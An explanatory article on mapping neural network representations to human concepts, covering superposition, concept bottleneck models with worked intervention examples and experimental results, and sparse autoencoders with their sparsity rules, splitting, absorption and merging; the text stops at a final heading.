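# Mapping neural network representations to human concepts with concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders

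## Neurons, directions and human concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Few of these numbers individually correspond to anything people have a word for. Concept-based interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies where in a network, if anywhere, concepts such as "striped", "underwater" or "plural subject" are represented. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) gives two reasons to look for these concepts: a user who knows which ones a network detected can see what information went into its answer, and an engineer can debug the network by changing them. Much of this research uses two families of methods, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders, which both rest on a few ideas about vectors.

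### Activations, neurons and directions

The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation. A layer with 512 units produces 512 numbers, which together mark a point in a space of 512 dimensions. This is the layer's activation space, and many papers call it a latent space. (The noun "latent" on its own has a narrower meaning: one unit of a sparse autoencoder.)

A neuron is one unit of the layer, and so one coordinate of that space. A direction is any vector d of length 1. The dot product h·d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ measures how far an activation h extends along d. For the direction (1, 0, 0, …, 0), it equals h₁, the activation of the first neuron. There are infinitely many directions, and most of them mix several neurons.

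Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, are the classic example of meaningful directions. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each "feature" it encodes has a direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A feature in this sense need not have a name, and it may or may not match a concept that people use.

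In some layers of a neural network, nothing distinguishes the individual coordinates from other directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible linear transformation to all word embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, would change what every coordinate means without changing the network's output. Coordinates form a privileged basis when the architecture treats them separately, usually by applying a nonlinear function to each one. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain both cases. Each block has a multilayer perceptron (MLP) whose hidden units pass through such a function, so they have a privileged basis. The block then adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, a running sum of everything earlier blocks produced. Neither the output nor the stream has a privileged basis.

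In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that are enough to make a verb agree with its subject. The sets of hidden MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP's output.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Even where the coordinates are privileged, one neuron often responds to things with no evident connection, which is called polysemanticity. In a well-known example from an image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. When Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

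The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation. A space with n dimensions can contain only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can contain many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network with more features than neurons can therefore represent each feature with its own direction, although the features will interfere with each other somewhat.

An example with two neurons and three concepts shows the mechanism. "Wheel" has the direction v₁ = (1, 0), "fur" has v₂ = (−1/2, 0.866) and "water" has v₃ = (−1/2, −0.866). These directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The table gives the values of both neurons and the readings along the three directions for inputs that contain one or more of the concepts at full strength.

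| Concepts in the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Along v₁ (wheel) | Along v₂ (fur) | Along v₃ (water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| fur | −0.5 | 0.866 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| water | −0.5 | −0.866 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| wheel and fur | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron moves away from zero for all three concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. Its value is −0.5 for both fur and water, so that value doesn't distinguish them. The directions distinguish the concepts better. When only one concept is present, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the error in those two readings completely. With wheel and fur together, both of their readings fall to 0.5. With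 all three, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for an input that contains none of them.

The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each concept is absent from most inputs. If each of the three concepts appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in about 0.7% of inputs. If each appears in half of all inputs, two or more appear together half the time, and the code is nearly useless.

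Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their toy networks compressed a vector x of synthetic features to a shorter vector h = Wx, then rebuilt the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the matrix W and the offset b are learned. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best solution is the triangle above. They warn that it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

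That warning became topical in autumn 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that superposition was the wrong explanation all along. Cammarata helped find the image-model circuit used to introduce the idea, and now interprets that circuit as ordinary generalization. In this account, a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and found that roughly 90% of these sides had one main function. Cammarata says the figure depends on the threshold for weak responses and on what counts as a single thing.

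*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), provides firmer measurements. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values examined to zero raised the prediction error of a related Qwen model by only 2.9%. However, some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, according to the study.

The disagreement arises partly because most of the older evidence concerns the inputs that make a neuron respond, while Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John" (the cracker is John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about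 1% of the time or less.

A network can be hard to understand even if its individual neurons are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the forum author inneratom-ai applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many descriptions for a person to read for each token.

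The case against superposition is strongest for hidden MLP neurons and may not apply elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. An interpreter has to search for directions in a layer without privileged coordinates, whether or not MLP neurons use superposition.

### Concepts and concept vocabularies

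A concept is a property that a person can name and judge present or absent in an input. For example, a person can check whether a bird in a photograph has a striped belly, but checking for "whatever makes unit 317 large" requires access to the network. A concept vocabulary is the fixed list of concepts that researchers match to a network's units. The list limits what they can find, because if a unit responds to something missing from it, the best available name will be approximate or wrong.

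The most dependable vocabularies come with human annotations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use a table of zeros and ones with a row for each attribute and a column for each image. Class labels from existing image datasets can also serve this purpose. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses 1,000 kinds of object, 397 kinds of scene, 47 textures and 7 facial emotions, among others, and treats each as a separate yes-or-no question. Annotations let researchers count how often a unit's response matches the label. However, Lee and colleagues note that a comprehensive set of concepts with labelled images is difficult to obtain.

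Word lists are far larger and need no annotators. Researchers often use the 20,000 most common English words. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) combines these with the first word from every synonym set in WordNet, a lexical database, to cover both formal and colloquial English, giving 98,619 words in total. Such lists don't specify which images a word fits, and they contain many words that no image could show.

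For a narrower task, researchers can ask a language model such as GPT-3 to list relevant concepts, or draw them from an ontology (a database of concepts and the relations between them) such as ConceptNet. Both methods give shorter, more relevant lists than a dictionary does. Neither supplies labels, and a language model may list properties of a bird species that aren't visible in the available photographs.

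### CLIP, cosine similarity and linear probes

Using a concept vocabulary without labeled images requires another way to measure how well a word such as "striped" fits an image. Most vision work uses CLIP for this. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs to vectors in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

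The measure of closeness in this space is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Their lengths don't affect it. Any two of the three directions in the triangle example are 120 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is −0.5.

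CLIP is trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each batch allows more than a billion combinations of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the others. The trained model can classify images into categories for which it received no labelled examples. It encodes the category names as text and picks the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50.

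CLIP gives every word a direction in the space it shares with images, so researchers can compute a graded score for a concept by taking the cosine similarity between the word's direction and an image's vector. The score reflects which texts accompany which pictures on the internet, rather than a person's judgement that the property is present, so a word can score well because it often accompanies a type of scene. The shared space also has no privileged coordinates, because rotating all image and text vectors together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged.

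When labels exist, researchers can use a simpler tool, the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict a labelled property. Training it amounts to searching for the direction that best separates inputs with the property from inputs without it. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can predict the property from the activations, but the network itself may not use that information.

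### Choosing the concepts first, or naming the units afterwards

One way to connect units with concepts is to choose the concepts before training and train a unit to predict each one. A concept bottleneck model does this in one layer and computes its answer from those predictions. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) classifies it as interpretable by construction, since each unit is named before training begins. The designer needs concept labels or a substitute such as CLIP scores, and the model has no unit for a concept the designer did not list.

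The other way is to learn the units first and name them later. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. It needs no labels, so it can find directions that match no concept on a prepared list. Klotz and colleagues caution that its units are not guaranteed to match concepts people find meaningful unless the autoencoder's built-in assumptions reflect the structure of the data.

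## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its answer in two steps, written f(g(x)). The first function, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts a value for each of k named concepts. These k values form the concept layer. The second function, f, computes the answer using only these values. In many CBMs, f is linear. It scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the concept values, and the model picks the answer with the highest score.

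Since the input affects the answer only through the concept values, a person can correct one of those values and let f recompute the answer. Such a correction is an intervention. Suppose a model distinguishes eagles from gulls with two concepts:

score(eagle) = 2 · hooked beak + white head

score(gull) = 1.5 · white head + 0.5

For a photograph of an eagle, g predicts 0.2 for "hooked beak" and 0.9 for "white head". The eagle score is 2 · 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.3 and the gull score is 1.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.85, so the model classifies the photograph as a gull. A person who can see the hooked beak sets that value to 1. The eagle score rises to 2.9, the gull score stays at 1.85, and the classification changes to eagle. Any value above 0.475 would have had the same effect.

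Correcting a concept score does not always improve the prediction. If the person had instead raised "white head" from 0.9 to 1, the eagle score would have risen by 0.1 and the gull score by 0.15, so the incorrect gull prediction would have led by more.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In 2009, before the name "concept bottleneck model" existed, researchers recognized faces and animals with models that predicted concepts first and then used them to predict the answer. Neural networks that predicted answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to k units and training each unit to predict one concept. Every training example needs an input x, an answer y and a label for each concept. The paper compares three ways of training the network.

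In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the inputs, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. In use, f receives g's predictions, which are less accurate than the labels f was trained on.

Sequential training fits g in the same way but then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adjust to g's usual errors.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing a combined loss over the training examples i:

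Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

Here L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C measures the error in concept j, and λ sets how heavily the concept errors count relative to the answer error. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer isn't trained to match the concepts. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

### The original experiments

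Koh and colleagues used two datasets. The first contains 36,369 knee X-rays, which radiologists had graded for the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. The ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, are ones that radiologists use to assign the grade. The second dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing color. The bird annotations were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows received that label.

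The table shows the errors on new images. The X-ray figures are root mean square errors, and the bird figures are percentages of wrong predictions. An ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

| Training | X-ray: grade | X-ray: concepts | Birds: species | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
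| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other methods. The probes recovered the concepts much less accurately than the CBMs predicted them, which favors training on the concepts directly when experts already know which ones matter.

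To test interventions, the researchers replaced predicted concept values with the true values from the dataset. Correcting just two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others, but it did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its f was trained on true concept values.

Interventions failed for a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, whose concept layer matched the real concepts so poorly that inserting the true values slightly increased the error. Interventions on X-rays helped less when f was linear than when it was a small neural network, even though both versions were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. On the bird photographs, interventions improved the independent and sequential models but not the joint one. Giving f the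 probability of each concept instead of an unbounded score fixed this, but raised the joint model's error without interventions from 19.9% to 22.4%.

The researchers also tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading cues. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of test images and the joint CBM 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and the model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

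### Borrowing concept labels from other datasets

The main obstacle to using these models is the shortage of concept labels. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) took concept labels from other datasets and added the concept layer to an already trained network.

For each concept, they trained a linear probe on the fixed network's activations for 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. The probe gives a direction c, and the concept's value for a new image with activation h is h·c / ‖c‖². Only f, which predicts the answer from the concept values, then needs training on the original task. They made f sparse, so that most of its weights are zero and each answer depends on fewer concepts.

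The results depended on whether the concepts suited the task. For classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant, a model using eight concepts from a dermatology dataset nearly matched the original network, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday categories, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% when the model used 170 general visual concepts.

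A second version takes terms related to each category from ConceptNet and uses CLIP's text vectors for them as the concept directions, so it needs no labelled concept images. With 527 terms, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 60.0%. This version works only if the network is CLIP's own image encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

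Adding a second predictor that uses the whole activation recovered most of the remaining lost accuracy and brought the CLIP version to 69.1%, but the answer then no longer depends only on the named concepts.

Thirty volunteers, mostly machine learning practitioners and researchers, then tried to repair models trained on misleading data. In one case, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected category and deleted those that seemed irrelevant, which took about 34 seconds per model. Average accuracy on that category in new images rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the volunteers' choices mattered. Retraining on images of the new kind, which the volunteers did not need, raised it to 82.4%.

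High accuracy doesn't show that the concept directions are right. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that even random directions can preserve enough information for a good classifier.

### Generating the labels with CLIP

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed the need for labelled concept images without restricting the network to CLIP. They built the concept list by asking GPT-3, for each category, which features matter most for recognizing it, what often appears around it, and which broader classes it belongs to. They then filtered out long phrases, near-duplicates, and concepts with no good match among the training images. They also filtered out concepts too close to a category name, because naming the category doesn't explain why the network predicted it.

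CLIP supplies the concept labels. The score for each training image and concept is the dot product of CLIP's image and text vectors. A linear layer g, on top of the fixed network, is then trained so that each unit's values follow the pattern of CLIP's scores for its concept.

They measure the match with a function they call cosine cubed. Let q be the list of one unit's values over all training images and p the list of CLIP scores for its concept, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

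sim(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

where the cube applies to every entry of the list separately. Training adjusts g to make the sum of these similarities over all concepts as large as possible.

Cubing preserves signs but gives extreme values far more weight. In an ordinary dot product, an image three standard deviations above the mean in both lists contributes 9 times as much as an image one standard deviation above it (3 · 3 against 1 · 1). After cubing, it contributes 729 times as much (27 · 27 against 1 · 1). A unit for "striped" therefore has to match CLIP mainly on the images that fit the word best, and small differences among the many ordinary images hardly matter.

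Oikarinen and colleagues checked this choice on the output units of an image classifier, whose correct names are known. The name with the highest ordinary cosine similarity was correct 10.4% of the time, averaged over four sets of images, compared with 63.3% for cosine cubed. An earlier measure reached 76.8%, but it isn't differentiable, so it can't guide this kind of training.

After training, they discard every concept whose unit has a similarity below 0.45 on held-out images, and fit a sparse f with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per category. The resulting model was the first CBM for ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts and classified 72.0% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network and 74.4% for the same network with a sparse final layer. Interventions work as before. For example, the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because its value for "a hat"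 was 2.70, and setting that value to zero produced the right answer.

CLIP's accuracy limits the quality of the labels, and for medical images Oikarinen and colleagues still recommend human labels where they exist. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapted the method to chest X-rays, taking concepts from GPT-4o and scores from a version of CLIP trained on medical images. Errors in machine-made labels remain an active research problem. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes CLIP's labels as noisy and often incomplete, and tests models with up to 97% of those labels removed. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) estimate the uncertainty of each label from a language model and account for it in training. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead extracts the concepts from the network's own representation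 and has multimodal models describe and score them.

### Taking labels from an object detector

A CLIP score applies to a whole image and doesn't show where in the image the concept is. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) point out in *VLG-CBM* that the label-free models included concepts such as "loud music", which no photograph can show. They still used a language model to list concepts, but took the labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a phrase.

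For each training image, the detector searches for the concepts listed for that image's category. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with a confidence above 0.15. The researchers drop any concept that never receives a box. They train g on these yes-or-no labels, partly with images cropped to a single box, and then fit a sparse f.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with the human annotations for the bird photographs. On average, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, but about 28% of its positive labels were wrong. VLG-CBM still did well when limited to an average of five concepts per category, which keeps explanations short enough for a person to realistically check. It identified 75.8% of birds correctly, compared with 53.5% for the label-free model. On ImageNet, the figures were 73.2% and 60.3%.

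Because the detector searches only for concepts listed for the correct category, a gull with a visibly hooked beak gets no "hooked beak" label unless that phrase is on the gull list. The labels therefore contain information about the category as well as the image, as did the majority-vote labels of Koh and colleagues. This can encourage leakage, in which concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

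### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to text. Its first model classifies texts, for example restaurant reviews as positive or negative. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, then produces the concept labels by scoring how similar each review is to each concept. Asking a language model to label every pair of text and concept would have taken about 267 million queries for one of the datasets.

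A correction step then sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. The language model and its concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores. Training again uses cosine cubed similarity, this time comparing all the concept values for one text. A sparse linear function f computes the answer from the concept values.

This model classified 98.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned model and 93.1% for the same model without the correction step. However, the correction step uses each review's correct label. For example, it gives a negative review that praises the food a zero for "amazing flavors" because that concept is on the positive list. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from concept values that encode whether the review is positive or negative overall.

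The concept values carried some of the intended meaning. Crowdworkers rated how well each concept fitted the texts with its highest values, and the average was 4.12 out of 5. Deleting the concept "overpriced" changed the model's prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews, and a separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about prices.

Sun and colleagues' second model generates text, which is harder because no list of concepts covers everything that determines the next word, so they added unnamed units beside the concept layer. The concept labels were the datasets' existing class labels, such as "sports" and "business" for news articles.

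The final layer could then ignore the named concepts and get the same information from the unnamed units. To prevent this, the researchers trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed units, and trained those units to reduce its predictions to a uniform guess. They tested interventions by setting one concept to 100 and the others to zero. On a dataset with 14 topics, the generated text matched the chosen topic 76% of the time, compared with 21% without this training.

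### Do the concepts help people decide?

Most intervention experiments take corrections from a dataset, as if a person would notice every error and always know the true value. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs with 705 participants in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

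Both models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. Each participant classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of them, and randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of support. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

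| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants who saw the concepts did better in both studies than those with no support, but they did not do significantly better overall than participants who saw only the model's answer. Displaying the concepts helped most clearly when the model misclassified an email. In those cases, 68% of answers were right when participants could see but not edit the concepts, compared with 55% when they saw only the model's answer.

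Participants were more likely to change incorrect concept values than correct ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the incorrect values and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where it is more subjective whether a concept applies, they changed 22% and 9%. Most incorrect values went uncorrected, and about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did.

Changing a concept was associated with better decisions only in the sparrow study, where participants were right on 88% of items when they intervened and 79% when they didn't. Excluding people who never intervened raised that group's accuracy to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). This comparison is weaker than the main one because people who chose to use the feature may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole gap, since the same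 exclusion made no difference in the email study.

Participants who intervened also rated the model lower than the answer-only group did on one question, whether it could outperform a human novice. They had seen more of its mistakes, so the lower rating may be reasonable. Both tasks were small, with two possible answers and six concepts, and the researchers expect that tasks with more categories would need more concepts and demand more of the user.

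## Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct a larger network's activations using only a few of its thousands of latents at a time. Training the SAE does not change the larger network. The method assumes that a dataset contains many concepts but a single image or sentence contains only a few, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. SAEs trained on a small language model's activations have produced latents that respond to, for example, Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

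### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder takes an activation h and computes a value for each of m latents:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

Each row of the matrix W is one latent's encoder vector. The latent's value is the dot product of this vector with h, plus an offset from b, or zero if that sum is negative. An SAE usually has several times as many latents as the activation has numbers, so it might have 32,768 latents for activations with 4,096 numbers.

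The decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ by adding up dictionary vectors:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here dᵢ is the dictionary vector of latent i, and c is a learned offset that is the same for every input. In the basic version, training minimizes the average of this loss over many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. With this term alone, an SAE could copy every activation perfectly by using two latents per neuron, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, and the latents would reveal nothing new. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the latents' values, so training switches off latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

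Researchers usually fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the latents' values and lengthen the dictionary vectors to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the latents sparser.

### An example with three latents

The triangle example used the directions v₁ for "wheel", v₂ for "fur" and v₃ for "water". Suppose an SAE has three latents, uses these directions as both encoder vectors and dictionary vectors, and has no offsets. Each latent's value is then the ReLU of the dot product between its direction and the SAE's input.

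For the activation 2v₁, which contains a strong "wheel" and nothing else, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns them into (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2v₁, so the reconstruction is exact.

For v₁ + v₂, which contains both "wheel" and "fur", the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstruction is 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂, half the input. The input has length 1, so the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25.

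The correct latents are active in the second case, but only at half strength. The ReLU can't restore these weakened readings, though it can remove false readings of absent concepts. A better encoder of this form wouldn't solve the problem, because no choice of weights and offset makes the "wheel" latent equal 1 for wheel alone, wheel with fur and wheel with water, but 0 for fur alone. Interference is weaker in spaces with more dimensions, where directions can be closer to perpendicular.

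### Different ways to enforce sparsity

Peng and colleagues trace the L1 version to work from 2011. The L1 penalty depends on how large the latents are as well as how many are active, so training makes them systematically too small. In the example with 2v₁, the correct latent value is 2. If λ is 0.2, a value of 2 gives a loss of 0.40, but a value of 1.9 gives 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39.

A top-k SAE enforces sparsity without a penalty by keeping the k largest latent values for each input and setting the rest to zero. An image of a blank wall therefore gets as many active latents as an image of a crowded street. Batch top-k applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. With k = 64 and 1,000 inputs, it keeps the 64,000 largest values in the batch, so some inputs get more active latents than others.

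JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Training controls the number of active latents rather than the size of their activations. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so researchers use a smoothed version of the jump to compute updates.

The table applies these rules to two inputs and four latents, with k = 2 and JumpReLU thresholds of 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25.

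| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Top-k | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Batch top-k | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0 |

The newer rules reconstruct activations better. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels. At the same sparsity, the L1 version explained 83.9% of the variance in the activations, top-k 89.5% and JumpReLU 89.9%.

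Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, sum several reconstruction errors in their training loss. In one form, the first 96 latents might have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts, since they can't rely on the later, more specialized ones. The other form nests the sparsity limits instead. All latents are available each time, but the SAE has to reconstruct the activation from the 64 largest latent values, then from the 128 largest, and so on.

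### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee human concepts

None of these losses refers to human concepts, so an SAE can reconstruct activations better while matching concepts worse. Suppose the three-latent example has a fourth latent with the dictionary vector v₁ + v₂, and only the largest latent may be active. For an input with wheel and fur, the fourth latent has the value 1 and reconstructs the input exactly. Inputs with only a wheel or only fur still activate their own latents and are also reconstructed exactly. This removes the error of 0.25, but the "wheel" latent is now zero for an image that contains both a wheel and fur.

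Fel and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known concepts by making collages of four objects, such as different gems, and passing them through vision models. Each SAE had as many latents as there were kinds of object, between 9 and 20. For each kind, they chose the latent and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present. Top-k SAEs averaged 81% accuracy on DINOv2, which is less impressive given that always answering "absent" would score 56% with 9 kinds of object and 80% with 20.

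Results are similar for language models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they found the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The latent for "b", for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Such latents seem to represent something like "this letter near the start", which is close to the human concept but not the same.

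### Splitting, absorption and merging

Feature splitting occurs when a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) measured this by predicting a token's first letter from only a few latents. For "L", using two latents instead of one sharply improved the prediction, so the concept was divided between them. A second latent made little difference for "N". Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

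Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific latent already represents that concept. Suppose a token has the general property "starts with s" and the specific property "starts with st", represented by perpendicular unit vectors g and s. Two separate latents would reconstruct g + s with values of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with the dictionary vector (g + s)/√2 can do so with a value of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single latent has a lower L1 penalty and counts only once toward a top-k limit. The "starts with s" latent can therefore stay inactive even though the token starts with s.

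Zhang and colleagues found a case of absorption in a top-k SAE with about 4,000 latents. The latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with s, and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st", which also responded to "estanding", a token that doesn't start with s. Across the SAEs they studied, almost none of the absorbing latents was a strict special case of the general one, and about half the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not start with the relevant letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, rather than a relation between a general concept and a specific one.

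In merging, the reverse of splitting, one latent represents two concepts that tend to occur together. If every image with a wheel also contained fur, the SAE would minimize its loss by using a single latent for v₁ + v₂ instead of separating them. Zhang and colleagues compared 58,104 pairs of concepts in which one includes the other, such as tokens starting with "w" and tokens starting with "wa". In 39% of the pairs, the same latent was the best match for both concepts.

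Sparsity affects all three problems, but no setting avoids them all. *A is for Absorption* reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Zhang and colleagues found that as the number of active latents increased, the share of a specific latent's inputs that also activated its more general partner rose from 41% to 91%, which is close to a proper hierarchy. The share then reached 99%, but by that point the latents had become polysemantic.

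### Do latents form meaningful hierarchies?

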